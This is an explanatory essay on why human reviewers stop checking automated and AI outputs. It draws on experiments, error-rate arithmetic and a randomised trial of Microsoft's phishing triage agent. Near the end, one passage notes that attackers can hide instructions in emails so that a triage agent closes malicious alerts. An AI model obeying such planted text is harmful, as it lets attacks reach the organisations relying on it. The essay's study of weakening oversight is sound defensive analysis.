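# When people stop checking AI: overconfidence in automated outputs in security, clinical and financial operations

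## What does it mean for human oversight to weaken?

Human oversight of automated systems means that people watch what software produces, check it, and overrule it when it is wrong. Payment companies, hospitals and computer-security teams depend on this oversight. Their software makes a first judgement on each case, and a person is responsible for the result. The software may apply rules that a programmer wrote, or it may be artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned patterns from data. Psychologists and engineers have studied this oversight for decades, first in control rooms and cockpits. One of their older claims is that people watch a machine less well once it has worked properly for a long time.

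Suppose a reviewer at a payments company must approve 400 recommendations from fraud-screening software in an eight-hour shift. The software marks each payment "release" or "hold", and nothing happens to the money until she confirms. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect, is called having a human in the loop. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds per payment. If the software gets eight of the 400 wrong, her job is, in effect, to find those eight. Four are frauds that it marked "release" (false negatives, where the software marks a real problem as harmless), and four are honest payments that it marked "hold" (false positives).

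One of the wrong holds is a payment to a supplier that the customer has paid every month for three years. If she holds it because the software marked it "hold", she makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. One of the frauds involves a new bank account for an old payee, and the software attached no warning to it. If she lets it through because there was no warning, she makes an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The two errors are harder to separate when software gives a recommendation on every case, as it does here, because approving a wrong "release" is both acting on a wrong output and missing a problem.

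Automation bias and automation complacency can both lead to these errors, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The reviewer shows it when she opens the file, sees the three years of regular payments, and still follows the system's recommendation to hold the money. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has been reliable, as when she stops opening the file after a month of sound recommendations. The company's records show only a click on "confirm" in both cases. If she confirms without examining anything at all, she is rubber-stamping.

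A reviewer over-relies on the software when, across the whole queue, she accepts its outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is the reverse, as when a run of false holds leads her to release payments that the software was right to stop. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind. People also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a reviewer may distrust the software and still confirm every output to finish her shift.

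Disagreement doesn't prove that she is checking, either. If she overrules eight recommendations at random, she will on average catch 0.16 of the eight real errors and add almost eight new ones.

### Origins of the research

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, where operators supervise automatic control of a plant. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, with little thought about whether it makes a workable job. Much of that work is monitoring, but earlier vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She noted that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

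Her deeper objection would hold even for a tireless operator. A company installs the computer because it can decide faster, or on more information, than a person, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The operator's skill also fades from lack of use (later writers call this deskilling), although the operator needs that skill in an emergency. The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. Its claim of impossibility is also strongest where the computer is much better than the person at making the decision being checked. The payments reviewer is better placed because she could phone the customer, which the software cannot do.

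Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced much of the vocabulary used in later work. They called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and traced disuse largely to false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring the base rate (the share of all cases that are real problems) when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also attributed part of the fault to designers and managers, using "abuse" to describe automating a function without regard for its effect on human performance.

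*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that later work cites most often for the two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same study in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target on a screen while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

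Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94.

In the same data, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. The aid improved overall performance but also produced errors that hardly occurred without it. An organisation that looks only at total accuracy would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

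In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. Their account makes the distinction less sharp than the textbook definitions suggest. The distinction is still useful, because a reviewer who never opens the file needs a different remedy from one who opens it and discounts what she finds.

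### Evidence with current AI tools

Most early research on automation bias studied rule-based aids and industrial controllers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, reviews the newer evidence. It concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks involving generative AI has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

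Bengio and colleagues' main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort result applies readily to the payments queue, where confirming takes one click and disagreeing might require filling in a form. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often a trained professional, with a career at stake, would let the same error pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that access to data on real use is limited and that long-term studies are scarce.

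### Three ways oversight weakens

Nearly all of this research studies people who could have caught an error but did not. Oversight can also fail when the person is attentive, or disappear altogether. For the payments company, we need to distinguish three cases.

The reviewer may start to skim because the software's recommendations have been sound for months, even though she still has the file, the time and the right to disagree. Her reviewer detection rate, the share of the software's errors that she catches, then falls although her instructions have not changed. This gets worse as the software makes fewer errors, because she sees them less often.

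Or she may concentrate fully and still have too little time, information or authority to disagree. Seventy-two seconds is too short for a telephone call. The payment history may be in a second system that she cannot open. Her supervisor may question every override. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes a real case. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. EDPS does not specify whether fixed rules or machine learning produced the categories. Client advisers were the human check and could formally change any classification, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged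 or forbade overrides. EDPS attributes the check's failure to these constraints, which is plausible, but it gives no figure for how many wrong classifications the advisers would have corrected under better conditions.

EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues. The system must allow intervention, and the overseer must have the relevant information, the power to overrule, and intentions that fit the role. Careful attention is therefore not enough, because an adviser who spots every mistake but has no power to correct them does not meet these conditions.

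Finally, the company may remove the review step. Suppose it stops requiring approval for payments that the software scores as very safe. The reviewer's queue falls from 400 to 150, she has more than three minutes for each, and her own results may well improve. Any frauds among the other 250 now go through without a person seeing them. Security teams have a similar practice called auto-closing, in which software dismisses alerts that nobody then examines. Removing review can be a sound decision if the reviewer caught almost nothing in those 250 payments and her approval mostly added delay. But the company also stops learning about errors in those payments unless somebody checks a sample.

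Rubber-stamping a system's recommendations has nearly the same effect on outcomes as removing the human reviewer. A person's name remains on each decision, but it is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the case. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for rubber-stamping, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running autonomously.

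### Failures of the joint system

Researchers describe such failures as sociotechnical because they arise from the interaction of software, people, workload and rules, and examining any one of these alone will miss part of the cause. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that automation changes human work without replacing the need for people. Decisions about how much to automate therefore have social as well as technical consequences.

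In the fraud with the new bank account, the software had no pattern for that trick, and the screen showed the payee's name but not the date on which the account details had changed. The reviewer was on her three-hundredth payment, and her manager's target counted payments cleared per hour. Changing any one of these might have stopped the money. An inquiry that blamed "human error" would be right that the reviewer approved the payment, but it would leave the next reviewer in the same position. Blaming the software alone would leave the target in place. Managers set such targets for reasons that include cost and speed.

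Alberdi et al. (2009) apply this point to the term "over-reliance". They warn that it can mislead people about the cause of the behaviour by suggesting that the person had the wrong attitude. Organisations then respond with training and new procedures, which do not address every mechanism behind the behaviour. The term is still useful for describing what people did, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation.

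### How much each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence on whether automation causes people to miss errors. The researcher decides who gets the aid, ideally at random, so a large difference between the groups is hard to explain by anything other than the aid. The design still limits what an experiment can show. The NASA report compares aided and unaided students only on errors of omission, because a student without an aid can't follow its wrong instructions. Students with the aid followed bad advice 3.92 times out of six on average, but this figure doesn't measure how much the automation added to their ordinary rate of mistakes.

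Experiments also simplify the work. The students' aid failed on 12 events in 100, and missing a gauge had no consequences for them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the study's results as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. A study of eighty students on a basic simulator is weak evidence for that alarm, although Skitka mentions a companion study with pilots that also found automation bias.

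An official inquiry is usually the best source on the cause of a particular failure. Investigators with legal powers can obtain internal messages, logs and testimony to establish who saw what and when. They cannot test whether a better-rested reviewer would have prevented the failure, so they must judge with hindsight how much to attribute to inattention and how much to workload.

Company statements come from the people with the best access to the logs, but those people also have the most to lose from disclosing what the logs contain. An admission against the company's own interest therefore deserves more weight than a statement that blames a supplier or a single employee. Press reports are often the only early account. They can establish that a failure happened, but their account of the cause is only as reliable as the documents and witnesses behind it. Surveys are the weakest evidence here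 because they record what people believe about their own checking, and a reviewer who has stopped noticing errors cannot report how many she missed.

Incident counts can be less certain than they appear. Ibrahim and colleagues had three large language models (AI systems trained to produce text) label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for over-reliance. They counted an entry only if all three models agreed, and one of the researchers validated the ratings. The yearly number of over-reliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as organisations deployed more AI, while their share of all reported incidents stayed substantial. But the models labelled written reports, and the definition covered any reliance without adequate verification, so a label does not establish that better checking would have prevented the harm.

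## Why do people miss more errors when a system is usually right?

The payments reviewer faces eight wrong recommendations in 400, an error rate of 2 per cent. Suppose the previous version of the software got 20 wrong per shift, or 5 per cent. She would then have found a mistake in about one of every 20 files she checked, and in most hours of the day. With the new version she has to open 50 files, on average, to find one, so nearly all her checks end with her agreeing with the software. After some weeks she decides that opening the file is a poor use of 72 seconds, so she glances at the recommendation and moves on to the backlog. The software still makes eight mistakes per shift, which look just like the 392 sound recommendations, and she now misses more of them.

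Her own experience makes this worse. If she hears only about the mistakes she catches, her estimate of the software's accuracy depends on how well she checks. Suppose she caught 80 per cent of the old version's mistakes and catches 40 per cent of the new one's. She used to see an error in 4 per cent of payments and now sees one in 0.8 per cent, so the error rate seems to have fallen by a factor of five. It has actually fallen by a factor of two and a half, from 5 per cent to 2 per cent.

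### The arithmetic of escaped errors

Let *e* be the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, and *d* the reviewer detection rate. The share of all outputs that are wrong and also get past the reviewer is:

Escaped errors = *e*(1 − *d*)

For 10,000 outputs, this gives:

| System error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong outputs | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
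| 2% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 2% | 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the reviewer still catches 80 per cent of errors, the better software cuts the number she misses from 100 to 40. If she catches only 40 per cent, she misses 120, which is more than with the old software. She would have to catch 50 per cent to match the old result. If the software's error rate fell to 1 per cent, the company could stop reviewing its output altogether and let through 100 errors, the same number as with the old software and a reviewer.

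A more accurate system can therefore let through more errors or fewer, depending on how far *d* falls. The danger is greatest when the improvement is moderate and the new software alone still makes more errors than got past the old software and its reviewer. If the new software alone makes fewer errors than that, fewer will escape than before, even if the reviewer catches none.

The formula gives every error the same weight and leaves out the mistakes a reviewer adds. If she wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, overruling 1 per cent of the correct ones adds 98 errors per 10,000 outputs.

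### When a check seems worth making

A reviewer who weighs the trouble of a check against its benefit to her will make it when:

*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, and *q* is the chance that a check would find the error. *L* is the loss she herself bears if the error gets through, and *c* is the time and effort the check takes her. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models of reliance that use similar factors: how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake.

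Suppose a check costs her the equivalent of £2 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a missed fraud causes her £60 worth of trouble with her supervisor. When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check is worth £2.40 to her and she makes it, but at 2 per cent it is worth only 96p and she doesn't. The customer, however, loses £500 to a missed fraud. To the customer, the check is worth £8 at the 2 per cent error rate, and it is worth making until the rate falls to 0.5 per cent. She stops checking at a little over 4 per cent, so between 0.5 and about 4 per cent she skips checks that the customer would want her to make. A clinician who confirms a wrong diagnosis is in a similar position, because most of the harm falls on the patient.

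Few people make this calculation consciously, but experiments with human colleagues suggest that *p* responds to experience. Cymek (2024) reviews several in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, which did not happen when the first checker was less reliable. In another, the researchers told some participants that their colleague was very experienced, but the colleague found only 66 per cent of the flaws. Those participants detected as many flaws as people who were told nothing about the colleague's experience.

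Raising *L* helps up to a point. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. The rule is therefore incomplete, since rarity seems to change how people look as well as whether they think looking is worthwhile.

### Searching for rare targets

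In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects, a rough imitation of x-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in 100 did.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation, which is that people learn to give up sooner, inspecting less of the display before they answer that nothing is there. In simple displays, some misses are hasty key presses that people correct if they get the chance. But letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect when they searched realistic x-ray images of luggage.

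In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's screening queue over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 per cent of the cases in the queue had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers during their normal work. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

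The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is a reasonable answer about motivation, but interruptions and workload may also have differed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

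Some kinds of error can be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Likewise, the payments reviewer might still be good at spotting duplicate payments but miss the trick with the new bank account.

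Most of these people were searching for targets themselves, with no earlier verdict to check. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) comes closer to the reviewer's situation. It analysed results from 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot's marks were complete for the first 240 pictures but left out five of the 24 defects in the last 80. On average, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, and students who worked alone found 4.2.

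Both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board with the mouse and took their time, so activity logs would have made both look careful. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked less attentively, as people sometimes do on shared tasks. The rarity of unmarked defects could explain the result equally well, because these students had encountered none before the last block, while the others had been finding defects themselves throughout. The robot may still have helped overall. If students working alone found the same share of all 24 defects in the last block, they caught about 20, while the robot's marks and the defects found by the students working with it total about 22.

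### Better recommendations and less effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* examines the effect of system quality directly, first with a mathematical model and then with an experiment. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's signal about a candidate. He can follow the signal or spend effort *C* to learn with certainty whether the candidate is good, and a correct decision is worth 1. He makes the effort when the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. This is the effort rule with *q* and *L* both equal to 1.

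When *C* = 0.2 and there are equal numbers of good and bad candidates, the recruiter's accuracy gets worse and then better as the machine improves. If the machine is no better than a coin toss, he investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. If the machine alone would be wrong about 25 per cent of candidates, he follows its strong signals without checking, and 4 per cent of his decisions are wrong. If it would be wrong about 3 per cent, his error rate falls to 1.2 per cent. The recruiter's perfect score with a useless machine depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain under a more realistic assumption.

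For the experiment he hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from real people's results in an OECD skills survey, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, or a practically perfect one. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback on 12 applications. The main analysis covers the other 32, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Adding his estimated effects to the averages for unaided recruiters gives these results:

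| Assistance | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 | 74% |
| Practically perfect | 84.8% | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, a large and statistically clear difference. Those with the better AI spent about as long as people with no AI, so the gap comes mostly from the group with the weaker AI working longer.

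The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the weaker AI was about 0.2 points ahead, at the edge of statistical significance (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, calls the results "clear and striking", but that description fits only the results on time. Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of the AI's errors each group caught, so the experiment can't confirm that *d* fell.

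Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same table. The better AI was right 85 per cent of the time alone, but only about 74 per cent with a recruiter in charge. The recruiters overruled it too often, so the larger problem was the errors they added. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That follows if accuracy on such a task is all that matters, but it is harder to defend where a reviewer can get information the software can't, such as by telephoning a customer.

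Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The wording alone might have changed how hard people worked, and he doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

### Why a second check adds less than it should

A company may add a second reviewer to catch more errors. If each reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and they work independently, only 9 per cent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both, so together they catch 91 per cent. Cymek gives this calculation but warns that people who know a colleague is doing the same task rarely work independently.

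The 91 per cent figure holds only if the second reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors the first one missed. If she sees "approved" next to a payment, relaxes, and catches only 30 per cent of them, the two reviewers together catch 79 per cent. A single reviewer working after software has the same problem, because she is the second checker. Her *d* applies to the cases the software got wrong, after she has seen its answer, so testing her alone on ordinary cases doesn't measure it.

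Cymek ran two laboratory experiments with images that imitated mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. When the marks were visible, second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, although they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than individuals did. In an earlier experiment that she reviews, pairs monitoring an automated chemical plant reduced their checking so much that together they checked about as many of its decisions as one person alone.

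Two attentive reviewers can also miss the same error. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes random misses from misses caused by something about the item. A second look may catch a random miss, but a miss caused by the item tends to recur. The payments screen didn't show when the account details had changed, so a colleague using the same screen would probably approve the same fraud. Wolfe (2024) found that misses in simple letter searches were mostly random, which favours double checking. That may not hold for errors made by fraud software or a language model, since a case that causes the software to err may mislead the reviewer for the same reason.

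### Fluent text and stated confidence

A reviewer with little time needs some clue about which outputs to check. In reports written by people, vague wording or a missing source can provide one. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that large language models produce invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and may add citations and a professional structure. Under the effort rule, this polish lowers *p* as much for wrong outputs as for right ones. It also lowers *q* for a quick read, and a thorough check against the source documents has a higher *c*.

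Suppose a model summarises 10,000 payment files and gets 200 wrong. If 150 of the wrong summaries were garbled, a reviewer could find those 150 by checking only the garbled ones. If all 10,000 read equally well, she would have to check about 7,500 against the files to find as many errors.

A confidence score could help a reviewer spot errors if low scores picked out the outputs most likely to be wrong. If right and wrong summaries alike score 95 per cent, the score doesn't help her tell them apart. Ibrahim and colleagues judged from other people's research that the models of the time could not express uncertainty reliably. They did not test this on working reviewers.

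### Does time pressure explain it?

Time pressure explains some of these misses, but the findings are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people tend to accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more time or concentration than they have. Cymek cites interviews in which health workers said double checks of medication were skipped when time was short, and an experiment in which people caught fewer of a machine's errors when doing several tasks at once.

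Extra time doesn't reliably restore detection, however. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets. Forcing them to answer more slowly didn't work, and neither did having two people search together. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but also increased false alarms. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each, and those without AI used about 20 seconds, so a shortage of time can hardly explain why recruiters with the better AI didn't look for longer.

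None of these experiments varied the deadline for people checking AI verdicts on the same cases, so the size of the deadline's effect is uncertain. More time would clearly help a reviewer who wants to call the customer, but it would probably help much less if the reviewer no longer expects to find anything wrong.

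## What do security analysts do with an AI's verdict?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection software raises an alert when network activity matches a rule, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. Much of the team's work is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts to dismiss and which to investigate.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how alerts are handled at a university security operations center (SOC) where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A tier-1 analyst, usually a student, claims an alert and looks up the outside address in public databases of malicious sites. She searches the logs for the internal device that contacted it, then traces the device to its owner. She writes up her findings and either closes the ticket or passes it to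 a tier-2 analyst, who has access to more systems. Passing it on needlessly wastes a colleague's time, but the investigation of a real attack can end if she closes the ticket by mistake.

AI can rank this queue to put the most likely attacks first, and it can propose a verdict. The researchers built an AI agent (a system that uses software tools as well as producing text) that does the tier-1 lookups and drafts the report. In one case, the agent found that 17 of 95 security scanners flagged a domain that a university device had contacted. It identified the device's owner and concluded that the device was probably compromised. An analyst reviews each draft and can send the agent back with new instructions.

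Some products also close cases automatically. When an employee reports a suspicious email, Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent resolves the alert if it classifies the email as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds an attack. Microsoft says more than 90 per cent of reported emails in most organisations are false positives, so analysts using the agent would no longer see most reported emails. The product has since become the Security Alert Triage Agent, which Microsoft says also covers identity and cloud alerts.

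### The Microsoft trial

The best evidence on how analysts respond to such verdicts comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. He had 167 professional analysts from outside the company sort 25 emails each into malicious and non-malicious, and assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts had no AI and saw the emails in random order.
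- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 analysts had the emails in that same order, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors for the analysts to catch. To create a false negative, he took a real attack, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation written for a harmless email. He created false positives in a similar way. Each queue held one planted false negative, one planted false positive, and four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts.

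The agent therefore appeared to catch four attacks in five, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. He told the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts that "malicious" was right about 80 per cent of the time and "not malicious" about 95 per cent. All the analysts could earn more by being fast and accurate, and correctly identifying an attack counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless email.

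This table gives the share of wrong answers for each kind of email:

| Email and verdict | Analysts shown verdicts | Analysts without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrongly called not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

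Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46 per cent of the time (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17 per cent for analysts without AI (about nine of 52).

Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to error rates. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp these verdicts, noting that the group with verdicts spent 53 per cent longer on malicious emails than the group without AI. The extra time supports his conclusion, but the error rates are less conclusive. Analysts without AI misjudged nearly half of the wrongly flagged emails, and each person saw only one, so the data are still compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points.

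Following the "not malicious" verdicts also made analysts much less likely to raise false alarms. Among harmless emails that the AI labelled correctly, they called 35 per cent malicious without AI and 14 per cent with its verdicts. Over one queue, they raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.3 more attacks. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst gained about four points by deferring and lost a little over one, so deferring was a sensible way to score points even though it let attacks through.

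### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono calculates that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute if they read only the emails it labels malicious, as they would with the real product. In the trial, they read all 25 emails. This headline figure also assumes that the agent makes no errors and that about 12 per cent of reported emails are malicious. If the agent is 80 per cent accurate and 20 per cent of emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

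In both cases he attributes 83 per cent of the gain to analysts not reading the emails that the agent calls harmless, and 17 per cent to its verdicts and explanations. Analysts who read the whole queue with verdicts finished only about 11 per cent faster than the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper's table of times is mislabelled. For the group with verdicts, it lists 2.8 "seconds" per malicious email, 1.8 per non-malicious email and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 non-malicious ones at 1.8 add up to 50, so the figures make sense as minutes, with 50.5 as the total for the whole queue.

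The trial also leaves some doubt about why the analysts missed the planted attack. Each analyst saw only one, so we can't tell from the results whether the same person would keep missing attacks, or whether trust would grow over months of use. For analysts with verdicts, the attack was always among the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless. For those without AI, it could be anywhere in the queue. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets simply because the targets are rare, so the order of the emails may explain part of the gap. Another group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, and its miss rates could have settled this, but Bono doesn't report them.

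The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, because the agent had recognised every one of those attacks. An email that fools the agent may be harder for people to spot too.

### What happens to 100 malicious emails

Suppose employees report 100 malicious emails and the agent catches 80 of them. The figures below are calculated from Bono's error rates for each kind of verdict, and he does not report them.

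| Arrangement | Missed among the 80 the agent catches | Missed among the 20 it doesn't | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 14.4 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Analysts review everything, with verdicts shown | 9.6 | 9.2 | 19 |
| "Not malicious" verdicts are auto-closed | 9.6 | 20 | 30 |
| Analysts review everything, and verdicts don't sway them on the agent's misses | 9.6 | 3.4 | 13 |

When analysts see the agent's verdicts, they miss about five fewer of the attacks it catches but about six more of those it doesn't, so the total they miss hardly changes. If the verdicts helped with the first group without hurting performance on the second, analysts would miss only 13 attacks in total.

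These totals are rough. The improvement on the 80 was not statistically significant, and if it was due to chance, the totals are 24 with verdicts shown and 34 with auto-closing. The paper's summary of overall accuracy also implies that analysts without AI would miss 21 attacks rather than 18.

### The case for auto-closing

Bono uses the 46 per cent figure to argue for closing these emails automatically. If analysts usually agree with a "not malicious" verdict, he reasons, the protective benefit of having them read the email is "minimal", and reading it takes time from the emails that matter. He says closing them automatically raises productivity without reducing protection.

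The trial doesn't support either claim. Analysts still caught 54 per cent of the planted attacks after seeing the wrong verdict, or about 11 of the 20 in the example. With an 80 per cent accurate agent and auto-closing, the share of attacks caught was 70 per cent, against 79 per cent without AI. Bono calls this difference statistically insignificant, and it shrinks to four points after he adjusts for the analysts' experience. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real drop, and the adjusted difference is still larger than the three points either way that he gives as an example of an acceptable change.

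His argument is much stronger on analysts' time. Suppose the 100 attacks are among 500 reported emails, the same proportion as in the trial. The agent flags 100 of the emails. At the trial's pace, an analyst checks those in a little over four hours and finds 70 attacks, or about one every four minutes. Checking the other 400 takes her about 12 hours. She finds 11 more attacks, at more than an hour each, and raises about 53 false alarms.

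A team could hide the verdicts on those 400 emails so that they don't influence the analyst. If she then did as well as the analysts without AI, she would find about 17 of the 20 attacks but raise about 133 false alarms. Whether checking the emails is worth 12 hours depends on how much damage a successful attack would do and what else she could do with the time, so a bank and a small retailer might reasonably decide differently.

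The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations, who repeatedly brought up prompt injection (hiding instructions to the AI in the text it reads) without being asked. An attacker who finds wording that leads the agent to close an alert can reuse it, and if alerts are closed automatically, no analyst will notice the pattern. The agent's miss rate could then rise well above 20 per cent for the attacks that matter most.

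### Alerts that nobody investigates

Many teams don't read every alert, although the comparison so far has assumed that they do when nothing is auto-closed. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Respondents said their organisations left an average of 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources. An investigation took about 75 minutes on average, and 74 per cent of organisations received more than 50 alerts a day. Investigating 50 alerts at that rate would take about eight people a full shift.

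Sixty per cent said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. Forty per cent said their organisation had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because it couldn't investigate the alerts. Disabling a rule is a cruder form of auto-closing because it removes every alert of that kind, including those about real attacks.

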